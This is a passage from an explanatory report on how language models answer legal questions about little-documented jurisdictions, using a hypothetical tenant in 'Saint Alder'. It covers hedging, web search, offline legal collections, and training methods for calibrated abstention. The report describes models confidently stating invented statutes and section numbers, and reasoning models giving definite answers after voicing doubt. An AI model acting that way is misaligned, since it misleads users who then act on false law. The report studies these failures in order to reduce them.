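The study covered only languages with plenty of digital text, so it doesn't show how people would read a hedge in Saint Alder's creole. Where speakers use "maybe" mostly for politeness, a plain statement such as "I have not learned this number" may work better than a softened one, though the study didn't test that.

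### The appeal of confident advice

Readers may also prefer an answer that hedges less. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked British adults how confident they would feel acting on advice about 18 traffic, planning and property problems. Lawyers wrote some of the advice and GPT-4o wrote the rest. When people didn't know the source, they rated the model's advice 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers' 6.74. The difference was smaller in a second experiment, 7.08 to 6.82. When people knew the source, there was no significant difference.

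In one of the problems, a man had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", which is not the name of a British act. The lawyer wrote "I presume" and named the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 as the law probably meant, so the reader could see the assumption and check it. The model repeated the wrong name and explained what its section 5 prohibits, as if that law existed.

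The experiments don't show that hedging caused the lower ratings, because the texts also differed in style and content. The preference was also modest, at half a point on a nine-point scale. But it suggests that developers who choose wording by what users like could end up with answers that are more confident than the model's knowledge justifies.

### Three replies to the tenant

Here is a confident reply to the tenant who moved out of a Saint Alder flat five weeks ago:

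> Your landlord had 30 days to return your deposit under section 12 of Saint Alder's Landlord and Tenant Act. That deadline has passed, so you can demand the full amount.

The act and section are wrong, the limit is out of date, and the landlord may be entitled to deductions. Only the statement that the deadline has passed is right, and it is worded no differently from the rest.

A blanket refusal avoids these errors:

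> I can't give legal advice. Please consult a qualified lawyer in your jurisdiction.

The model could use the same words with a Californian whose question it could answer well. As with a general disclaimer, the tenant can't tell from them how much the model knows about Saint Alder.

The third reply hedges claim by claim. The right-hand column explains each part.

| Reply | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "You rented in Saint Alder, so this answer is about the law there." | States the jurisdiction, so that the tenant can correct a misunderstanding |
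| "Your landlord almost certainly had to return your deposit by a set deadline, minus any proper deductions. Most places with similar legal systems require this." | Gives the likely rule and the reason for believing it |
| "I don't know the exact number of days. Limits like this are usually 30 days or less, so after five weeks yours has very probably passed." | Separates what the model doesn't know from what it can infer |
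| "I don't know which section contains the rule. Look for the part on deposits in Saint Alder's act on residential tenancies." | Leaves out the section number but says where to look |
| "Check the number of days and whether the act covers your kind of tenancy. Make sure the copy includes recent amendments." | Names the facts to check and warns about old versions |
| "You can write to your landlord today without a section number. Give the date you moved out, ask for the deposit back and ask for a list of any deductions." | Gives a useful step that doesn't depend on the missing facts |
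| "If you may need to go to a tribunal, ask its office now how long you have to file a claim. I don't know that limit, and it could be short." | Protects the tenant against a deadline the model can't state |

The model hedges only two claims in its reply and gives a reason for each. It writes "almost certainly" where it is 95% confident and "very probably" where it is 90% confident. It states the gaps in its knowledge plainly, without words such as "may" or "possibly" that could make the law itself sound doubtful.

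The reply is several times as long as the confident one, which is a drawback for someone reading on a phone. A shorter version could drop the first sentence if the tenant has just named the country, and the last if they only want to write a letter. It should keep the statement that the section number is missing, because the tenant asked for the number.

### What if the tenant skips the hedges?

Many readers will ignore the hedges in an answer. People in a medical experiment accepted 48% of the wrong answers even when those answers were hedged in the first person. A good way to test a reply is therefore to consider what a reader would believe if they ignored every "probably" in it.

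A tenant who skims the third reply this way would correctly believe that the landlord had to return the deposit by a deadline and that the deadline has passed. Leaving out the section number protects even readers who ignore the hedges. If the reply had said "I'm not certain, but I think it's section 12", the same tenant would put a false section number in the letter.

Suppose 100 tenants each receive a hedged guess at a section number, and 15 of the guesses are right. If the tenants respond as people did in the medical experiment, about 41 of the 85 given a wrong number will use it, and so will about 13 of the 15 given the right one. Leaving the number out would then prevent about 41 wrong citations and lose about 13 correct ones. This estimate is rough because the tenants want a number for a letter, while the people in the experiment were choosing between yes and no.

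A citation may also weaken the hedge next to it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experimental evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer. If the model says "Section 12, though I'm not sure," the section number may therefore lead the tenant to trust the answer despite the hedge.

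The third reply does depend on a hedge when it says that the deadline has very probably passed. If Saint Alder allowed 60 days, a tenant who overlooked the words "very probably" would write to the landlord too early, which would do little harm. The tribunal's time limit matters far more, so the reply doesn't estimate it.

When a model doubts most of what it could say about a country's law, it should make fewer claims, because adding more hedges would not make the reply safer. If every sentence included "possibly", the tenant would be no better able to tell the firm claims from the doubtful ones than with a disclaimer. In the medical experiment, frequent first-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

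## Do web search and pointers to official sources solve the problem?

A model that never learned section 34(2) could look it up. Most chatbots can now search the web, and models generally do much better when they can read a legal text than when they rely on memory. Search could solve the tenant's problem if Saint Alder's current law is online and software can find and read it, but the laws of small jurisdictions often don't meet those conditions.

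### From the question to section 34(2)

To answer the tenant, the model has to find the island's tenancy act, get the current text, find any regulations under it, read everything correctly and apply it to someone who moved out five weeks ago. Suppose it succeeds at these steps 90%, 60%, 70%, 95% and 95% of the time, given that the earlier steps succeeded. It then completes all five in 34% of attempts. If it read and applied the law perfectly, this would rise to only 38%, while a source that had the current text 90% of the time would raise it to 51%.

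The first search can fail if the model looks for the wrong country's law. Even if the query names the island, the top results may be about the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, which has the same title as the island's act and far more readers. In the test by Ceron and colleagues, web search roughly doubled how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 defaulted to an American context.

Finding the right provision is hard even when the search covers only one country's law. *VLQA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well search programs could pick out, from 59,636 articles of law, the ones relevant to questions that Vietnamese citizens had posted on legal advice websites. The best program without special training found 54% of the relevant articles in its top two results and 78% in its top ten. A program trained on about 2,100 of the questions found 63% in its top two. Saint Alder has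 far fewer provisions for a search program to confuse, but it is unlikely to have thousands of expert-checked questions for training one.

The next step is to get the *consolidated text*, the act with all its amendments worked in. Some governments publish only the original act and, separately, each act that amends it. A model that finds only Saint Alder's 2011 act will report a limit of 30 days. Secondary sources go out of date too. An answer on one of the Vietnamese advice websites gave the basic salary as 1,490,000 dong a month, citing a 2019 decree, but a 2023 decree had raised it to 1,800,000.

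Search engines can favour pages that describe outdated law. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, built a test from South Korea's fire-safety law, which the government reorganised in 2022 by splitting one code into two. They report that commercial search engines often ranked pages about the old code first because those pages had collected more clicks over the years.

Readers may not be able to tell from a copy of a law whether it is up to date. In *An Senegalese Legal Texts Structuration Using LLM-augmented Knowledge Graph*, Kane, Allaya and colleagues (2025) collected 7,967 articles from 20 Senegalese legal documents, many of them from government websites. Their list dates the last update of the labour code to 1997 and gives no date for the criminal code or the two codes of procedure. The legislature may not have amended the labour code since 1997, or the websites may lack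 a newer version.

Regulations can require another search because one may rely on a definition in another. One question in the Korean test asks whether an open corridor counts towards a storey's floor area, which helps decide whether the storey is legally "windowless" and needs extra fire equipment. The fire-safety decree contains the test for a windowless storey but takes its definition of floor area from a decree under the Building Act. A search for text similar to the question tends to find the first decree and miss the second. Chae and colleagues wrote a program that follows the citations between provisions. It raised the share of relevant provisions in the top ten results from 48.7% to 53.3% with one search model, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with another.

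The tenant could have the same difficulty. Saint Alder's act might tell tenants to file a claim "in the prescribed form" but leave the form and fee to regulations that nobody has put online. Court judgments may be missing as well. Kane and colleagues found only one available collection of Senegalese case law, a 2019 volume on land. If a court has interpreted the deposit rule, the model and the tenant may both be unable to find out.

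The model also has to read what it finds. Many recent Senegalese documents exist only as scans, so the newest law can be the hardest for software to use. About 2% of the Korean provisions contained tables or formulas that the official website displays as images, and the detailed annexes were PDF files. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe them and corrected the results by hand. Nobody makes those corrections when a chatbot answers a tenant, so one misread digit could turn 21 days into 27.

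### What if part of the law is missing?

A model that finds an act but not its regulations should recognise that the regulations are missing. The Korean study tested this skill with 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked provisions. Models answered with no documents, with both provisions, and with only the first. When they had only the first, they were instructed to choose "cannot be determined" if the evidence was insufficient, and this was always the correct answer.

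| Model | Right with no documents | Right with both provisions | Chose "cannot be determined" with one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 72.1% |

Every model got at least 79% right when it had both provisions, but when one was missing, four of the five gave a definite answer about half the time. Skill at using complete evidence didn't make a model better at noticing that evidence was incomplete. Qwen3 32B did slightly better than GPT-4o with both provisions and much worse with one.

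Some of these definite answers were correct. The models got 56–67% of the questions right with no documents, so some had probably learned the missing provision in training. A model would have learned much less about Saint Alder's law, so more of its answers would be guesses. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. All five models are old or small by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may detect gaps more often.

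Chae and colleagues also further trained both Qwen3 models on legal texts. The models became more accurate when given no documents or both provisions, but less likely to choose "cannot be determined" when one provision was missing. Training a model on the few available Saint Alder acts could therefore make it more likely to answer even when it lacks a provision it needs.

### Does search make legal answers accurate?

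An early experiment at Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab found that retrieval improved some answers and worsened others. In autumn 2023, Mukk, Queffelec and Cargnelutti asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B ten questions about French law, in English and in French (*Open French Law RAG*). The models answered each question from memory and again with four excerpts retrieved from a collection of more than 800,000 articles of law in force. A French legal scholar on the team assessed all 80 answers.

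| Result | From memory | With excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a hallucination | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| Completely accurate | 5% | 15% |
| Inaccurate overall | 7.5% | 17.5% |

The other answers were partly accurate. Of the 160 excerpts, 114 were irrelevant. For a question about the principles of environmental law, the search returned a decree about wine and an order about an entrance exam for the forensic police. For a question about how long a car could stay parked before the authorities impounded it, Llama 2 used an excerpt that applied only to motorbikes and stated a false 48-hour limit. Llama 2 produced six of the seven inaccurate answers that used excerpts. With only ten questions, the rise in inaccurate answers could be chance, but the irrelevant excerpts show how search can add errors.

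Commercial tools for lawyers had similar problems. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions about American law. Both companies had promoted retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. Their tools hallucinated on 17–33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did on its own. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately, but in one answer it applied an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had already overruled.

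Magesh and colleagues explain that legal relevance depends on place and date as well as wording, but most search systems rank documents mainly by how similar their text is to the question. A model may also follow a rule it saw often in training instead of a different one in the retrieved document. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about English tenancies could apply English rules even after retrieving Saint Alder's act.

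The systems in that study are now out of date. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions that practising lawyers wrote about American law. The models could search the web and a free database of court opinions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement the lawyers had set and its links led to the authorities it cited.

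The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions with search and 8.7% without. The weakest model with search, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 12.6%, which was still higher than any model scored without search. An answer could fail by leaving out one required point, and Claude earned 85.4% of the available marks when partial answers counted. The 57% of its answers that failed therefore didn't necessarily contain false law, and these figures aren't comparable with the hallucination rates in the earlier study.

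Search helped the strongest models most, and Drozdov and colleagues conclude that these models' advantage came from finding and reading the law rather than remembering it. But more searching didn't produce better results. Kimi K2.6 used its tools an average of 112 times per question, compared with 29 for Claude, and was fully correct on 15.5% of the questions. If Saint Alder's current act isn't online, a model can't find it by searching longer, and a better model will have the same trouble.

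The test covered only American law, which has an unusually good supply of free online text, and Drozdov and colleagues leave other countries to future work. The results are strong evidence that search helps when the law is available online, but they don't show how much it would help for a country whose law is mostly offline.

### A national collection on a phone

A developer can collect one country's statutes and build a chatbot that answers from them instead of searching the whole web. Kamal, Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context*, did this with the constitution and 1,083 acts from the Bangladeshi government's website. They removed repealed provisions and divided the rest into 36,029 passages. Their system fetches the three most relevant passages for each question, and a small model answers from them. The system runs offline on a Pixel 6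 phone and takes 15–40 seconds to answer.

This makes the system less likely to rely on foreign law or repealed rules, because the collection contains none of the former and fewer of the latter. A practising lawyer rated 50 answers at 4.16 out of 5 on average, and none below 3. But only one lawyer took part, and another model had written the questions from passages in the collection, so the law needed to answer them was usually there. Real users will ask about things the collection lacks, which include all case law and regulations. The system also answers in English even when the question is in Bangla.

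The training may also have discouraged the model from admitting such gaps. Kamal and colleagues discarded 35% of the candidate training examples because the answers were too short or contained phrases such as "does not provide", which they took to mean that the passages couldn't answer the questions. Removing these examples makes sense if the aim is to teach legal reasoning, but it left the model with few examples of how to respond when the passages don't contain the relevant law. A version for Saint Alder would need such examples more than most.

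Kamal and colleagues suggest that any country with its statutes in digital form could copy the method. If a country's acts exist only on paper or as scans, someone would first have to transcribe them and then add each new amendment.

### Where can a model send people?

When a model can't find or verify a rule, it can name a source that might have it. The main kinds of sources offer the tenant different things.

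| Source | What the tenant may get there | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Official gazette | The exact text of a new act or amendment | A consolidated text |
| National law website | The current act | Recent amendments and regulations |
| Legal information institute | Free copies of acts and judgments | Many judgments and the latest acts |
| Law library | Texts that are not online, and help finding them | Advice on the tenant's own case |
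| Legal aid office | Advice on the tenant's own case | Staff, or help for people above an income limit |

Legal information institutes publish law online for free. PacLII, run by the University of the South Pacific School of Law, lists 20 Pacific jurisdictions, from Papua New Guinea to Pitcairn. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies (IALS) in London reports that AfricanLII gives access to legislation and cases from 16 African countries. IALS also lists a digital library, entirely in French, with every issue of the official gazette of OHADA, which makes common business law for a group of mostly French-speaking African states.

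A country's presence on such a list doesn't mean that the online collection of its law is complete or current. PacLII's home page showed an update on 9 April 2026, but that date doesn't apply to every act and court on the site. GlobaLex's *Sources of Online Legal Information for African Countries* warns that African law has few comprehensive databases, that few law libraries have complete collections, and that much of the information in one well-known set of links is out of date. It suggests starting with AfricanLII, government websites and CommonLII, which covers Commonwealth countries.

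Some of these services have little secure funding. PacLII depends entirely on donations, according to its *Funding Support* page. In October 2025, its host university, USP, signed an agreement with Papua New Guinea's justice department to help keep the site running, according to Islands Business' *USP and Papua New Guinea's Department of Justice forge landmark partnership*. mySociety's *The state of African Legal Information Institutes* notes that charities have given such institutes little compared with services that publish political or financial information.

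Who runs a legal information institute also matters. AfricanLII's *LIIs in Africa Impact Report* (2022) says that institutes run by charities or universities repeatedly struggle to get material from public bodies. At the time, these included the institutes for Ghana, Malawi, Sierra Leone and Zambia. Courts or governments ran others, including those for Kenya, Namibia and Uganda. A model could reasonably be more cautious about whether the collections run by charities or universities are up to date.

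### Invented and dead links

A pointer doesn't help if the link doesn't work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links in answers from ten models and research tools, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links didn't open. For 3–13% of the links, the Wayback Machine, a large public web archive, had no copy either, which suggests the page never existed. The questions were about finance, science and technology. For a small government's website, a missing archive copy is weaker evidence that a link is invented, because the archive may never have saved the page.

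Models can remove most broken links by testing each link before they answer. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept suggesting links that the tool had already flagged.

The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of the links, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated access. When the researchers tried a sample in an ordinary browser, 89% led to pages that were live or that a person could reach. A model that can't open a gazette's website should say so and still give the address, because the tenant may be able to open the site.

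A working link can still lead to the wrong law. In the American test, 4.3% of the models' answers met every legal requirement but failed because a link was invalid or didn't lead to the intended authority. For Saint Alder, linking to the home page of the national law website and giving the title of the act is safer than constructing a long address for section 34(2). The tenant has to do one more search, but can still find the act if the website changes.

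### When is a pointer enough?

A pointer alone can be enough when the person can open the source, understand it and find the answer in time. If Saint Alder's government publishes an up-to-date tenancy act with 60 sections and a part called "Deposits", the tenant can probably find section 34(2) in a few minutes. A lawyer who asks where to find the island's company regulations may only want a link.

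A pointer to 15 years of scanned gazettes leaves the tenant without usable help. To get from the 2011 act to today's rule, the tenant would have to know that amendments exist, find the right one and work out how it changes section 34. Someone who speaks only the island's creole may be unable to read the gazettes at all. In such cases the model should do as much of the work as it can and refer the tenant to someone who can help with the rest, such as a tribunal clerk or a legal aid adviser.

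People without an internet connection need an offline source. In 2023, AfricanLII introduced Pocket Law, a USB stick that holds a copy of a legal information website and updates when the user is back online. A library or advice office could use one to look up an act for the tenant.

A referral to an adviser isn't always an independent check, because the adviser might ask a chatbot the same question. Most of the legal aid organisations in HiiL's survey used ChatGPT. The model should therefore suggest that the tenant ask for a copy of the relevant section, which the adviser can only provide by finding the act.

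Even a good pointer should come with the general principle, so that the tenant can write to the landlord before looking up the section.

### When the search finds nothing

If a search doesn't find a rule, the rule may still exist. In the French experiment, GPT-4 answered one question by saying that the excerpts didn't mention any need for an environmental impact study before opening a campsite. A reader could easily conclude that no study was necessary, but French law does require one for some campsites.

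The model may also fill the gap from memory and present the result as if the search had found it. The tenant would then trust a guess more because a search came before it. Manrique and colleagues consider a wrong or invented citation more dangerous to a legal user than a hedged non-answer, because the citation is plausible and people can act on it.

A model that finds nothing could tell the tenant:

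> I searched Saint Alder's government website and a free regional law database but couldn't find the island's tenancy act. There may still be one, because not all of the island's law is online. In similar legal systems, landlords have to return deposits by a deadline, usually 30 days or less, so your landlord's deadline has probably passed. You could ask the tribunal office for a current copy of the act and the time limit for making a claim.

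The reply lists the places the model searched, so the tenant doesn't waste time on them. It also makes clear that the deadline comes from other legal systems, not from a Saint Alder source.

More often, the search will find something incomplete, such as the 2011 act without its amendments. The model should then report that section 34(2) of that version sets a 30-day limit and say that it couldn't check for later changes. The 30-day limit is out of date, but the section number is right, so the tenant can ask the clerk whether section 34(2) has changed since 2011.

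## How could a model be trained to be calibrated about unfamiliar law?

When a search finds no copy of Saint Alder's tenancy act, a model can still give a section number from memory, and ordinary training encourages it to do so. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors covers only the first stage of training, but they argue that many errors survive the later stages because of how developers grade models.

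### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help its score. A model that can search still has this incentive to guess whenever the search fails.

Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 section numbers from small jurisdictions and gives one point for each correct answer. The first model has learned 30 of them and answers "I don't know" for the rest, so it scores 30. The second has learned the same 30 and guesses the other 70. It gets four of those right, so it scores 34 but gives 66 false section numbers. If the developer keeps the model with the higher score, they will keep the one that guesses.

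Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade answers as simply right or wrong. They propose giving each question a stated confidence threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above t, as with the answer threshold for the tenant's question. At a threshold of 75%, the cautious model still scores 30 points, while the guesser's score falls to −164.

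"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the confidence threshold in a test's instructions, because no single model can do best under every unstated penalty for wrong answers. It also proposes adding these penalties to the main benchmarks, since the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh a few separate hallucination tests.

Developers choose their own training rewards, so they don't have to wait for the benchmarks to change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) takes this objection seriously but argues that benchmark reform is still necessary, partly because one such training method reduced hallucinations only by making the model less useful. By the paper's standard, reform would be optional if training alone brought the remaining error below 10% on a suitable abstention test.

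### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest training method is to show a model examples of questions it should decline. The developer needs questions with verified answers and a record of how the model answers them. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this, called R-Tuning, on two small models. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then trained each model to reproduce the resulting answers.

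For Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval, this cut the average share of wrong answers on four sets of factual questions from 61.4% to 11.3%, but it also cut the share of right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. On school mathematics, which the training did not cover, an R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right without the training.

Section numbers create another problem because a model can guess them. A model that picks at random among the 60 sections of Saint Alder's act has about a 99% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 tries, so the method would treat section 34(2) as something the model knows. For this kind of fact, a developer should require the model to be right in most attempts.

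### Rewarding right, wrong and missing answers differently

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual score treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues instead gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. To score the answers, the program needs a verified answer to each question.

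The method compares the reward for each of several answers to the same question with the group's average. Suppose a model answers the tenant's question four times, twice with a false section number, which scores −1, and twice with "I don't know", which scores 0. The average is −0.5, so each abstention is half a point above average and each false number half a point below. A two-way reward would score all four answers the same, and the model would learn nothing from them.

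When Llama 3.1 8B was given supporting documents, its wrong answers on a set of factual questions fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-way reward produced more right answers (60.3%) but also more wrong ones (39.5%), and the model almost stopped abstaining.

If a model is rewarded +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, it scores best by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. That threshold is too low for a question about an appeal deadline. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 should raise the threshold to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 should reduce it to 25%. When Wei and colleagues tried all three rewards for abstaining, the model abstained on 33.7% of questions at 0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 15.4% at −0.5.

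The reward doesn't always have this much effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained three models with the same three rewards on three sets of trivia questions. In eight of the nine pairings of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 points across the rewards. One possible reason is that this method learns only from differences in reward within a group of sampled answers, so it learns nothing when all of them are wrong or all are abstentions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns more generally that training may never reach the behaviour that a scoring rule makes optimal in theory.

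### Does the model abstain better or answer better?

A model may have a lower error rate after this training because it gives more right answers, not because it has become better at recognising its own errors. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing methods at the same coverage. The models would originally have given wrong answers to 84.3% of the questions that the three-way reward taught them to decline. A filter on the untrained models, which withheld the answers whose meaning varied most between samples, did equally well, since 84.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong. The remaining advantage of the training came from better answers.

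They therefore trained models only to be accurate, then added a probe to filter out doubtful answers. At the same coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than with the three-way reward and 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning. The advantage over the three-way reward came entirely from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the filter was slightly worse on average.

Even if the error rates were equal, a filter would suit legal questions better because a developer can change its threshold without retraining the model. The same system could apply a strict threshold to questions about appeal deadlines and a lenient one to questions asked out of curiosity. But someone has to fit the probe on answers already marked right or wrong, and a developer may have none for Saint Alder.

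### Rewarding honest probabilities

A model can also learn to state how likely its answer is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), gives a model one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence.

Let p be the true probability that the answer is right and q the probability the model states. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

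p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q. The other term is a square, so it is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. A scoring rule is called *proper* if, as here, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

Adding the average point for a right answer, which is p, gives the full reward:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

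An honest model therefore scores p² on average, and it scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If a section number has a 15% chance of being right, a model that states 15% scores about 0.02 on average, while one that states 91% scores −0.56.

Some other proper rules can reward deliberate errors. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalty. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer given with an honest 15% confidence would earn −0.27 on average, while a model could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be false and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds one point.

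In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for calibration, using questions that came with passages of text. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions. A legal model is similarly missing information when it finds an act but not its regulations. On new questions of the same kind, the expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

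This method gives one probability for a whole answer. The tenant needs separate probabilities for the principle, the number of days and the section, so a developer would have to split each answer and score each part.

### Learning from another model's probabilities

These methods need verified answers, which are scarce for small jurisdictions. Demir tried to avoid that requirement through *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate another model's output. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model that can run on a firm's own computer, to imitate Jev, the most cautious decision model in the test of missing American case holdings.

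Demir prepared 10,000 training questions in the same way as that test. The student learned to match Jev's probabilities for the options, including "none of these", without seeing the right answers. Another copy of Qwen3-8B learned from the right answers instead.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong picks | Needless abstentions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
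| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Trained on the right answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Jev itself | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.056 |

The student became about as accurate and cautious as Jev, and better calibrated, after 90 minutes of training on one graphics processor. It made more wrong picks than before training because it had previously answered "none" to most questions, whether or not that was right.

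The test used the same kind of American case-law questions as the training, and Demir trained each version only once. Distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher is 90% confident in a wrong Saint Alder section number, the student will learn that confidence, and nobody will notice without verified answers. The method reduces the need for labels only where someone has already checked that the teacher is calibrated.

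### Stating the stakes in a prompt

Prompting can produce some of this behaviour without training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer was worth +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention +0.4. Under this scoring, answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 70% confident. In the same prompt, they asked for a confidence figure and listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence.

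To see whether the models declined the right questions, the researchers then made them guess the answers they had withheld. With the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, and got 35.5% of those wrong. With no special instructions, it answered 97% and got 53.3% wrong. The prompt led it to withhold 63.6% of its wrong answers and give 80.8% of its correct ones.

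Across three models, a combined measure of those two shares was 28.7% better than with the best alternative at the same coverage. But for GPT-5 mini alone, rejecting answers with low stated confidence worked slightly better, with 32.3% wrong. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure had unpredictable effects, reducing coverage to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Zong and colleagues found that the reward stated in the prompt for abstaining had the most influence, while asking the models for their confidence kept them from declining too often. A legal chatbot could raise that reward for questions about deadlines without retraining its model. But the prompt gives the model no new information about which statutes it has learned.

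### Does reasoning training make abstention worse?

Developers train *reasoning models* to work through a problem in writing before answering, usually with rewards for correct final answers. This training could help a model notice a gap in its knowledge, but could also encourage the model to keep going until it has an answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many with missing information, false premises or no known answer. Reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, but that figure comes from only two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, each compared with its version without the training. Both often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Making a model larger had almost no effect on how well it abstained.

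Later work found the same problem more widely. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families and found that the reasoning versions were weaker at abstaining relative to answering. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings.

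The reward seems to matter more than the reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. They trained four small models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the written reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models still answered ordinary questions well. Damani and colleagues, whose reward included the Brier score, found that reasoning about uncertainty also improved calibration.

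Most of these questions have no definite answer, but the tenant's question has one that the model hasn't learned. The results apply more directly to a tenancy question that names no country or asks about a statute that doesn't exist.

### Would calibration learned in California hold in Saint Alder?

None of these experiments trains a model on one country's law and tests it on another's. The closest evidence comes from training on one set of general questions and testing on another, and it is mixed.

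Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model on one set of factual questions, and it then gave fewer wrong answers on three other sets and almost as many right ones as before. On the hardest set, without retrieval, the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 64.7% to 16.0%. But it answered only 8.2% correctly, so about two thirds of the answers it still gave were wrong, compared with 30% on the set used for training.

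Terven and colleagues also trained a separate program to replace their P(True) filter for Qwen3-14B's answers. On the trivia collection used for training, the program raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On another collection, 43.0% of the answers it released were wrong. Because the thresholds required at least 65% or 85% confidence, the program, like the filter, did worse there than releasing nothing.

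It could still rank answers on the new collection, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.85 on the original, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were correct. Calibration also weakened in the study by Damani and colleagues, where calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on six other sets of questions, though ordinary reinforcement learning did worse, at 0.46.

A change in how often the model is right can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a model gives 1,000 section numbers for California, 800 of them right, and 1,000 for Saint Alder, 150 of them right. In both places, a warning signal doesn't flag 90% of the right numbers and 20% of the wrong ones. In California, that leaves 720 right numbers and 40 wrong ones unflagged, so 95% of the unflagged numbers are right. In Saint Alder, it leaves 135 right and 170 wrong, so only 44% are right.

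The signal separates right from wrong answers equally well in California and Saint Alder, but a model calibrated on California law would state 95% confidence in its answers about Saint Alder. A developer who knew the model's approximate accuracy on the island's section numbers could correct for this. Law may also be harder than the example suggests, because the signal may work less well outside California.

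### A training set for the tenant's question

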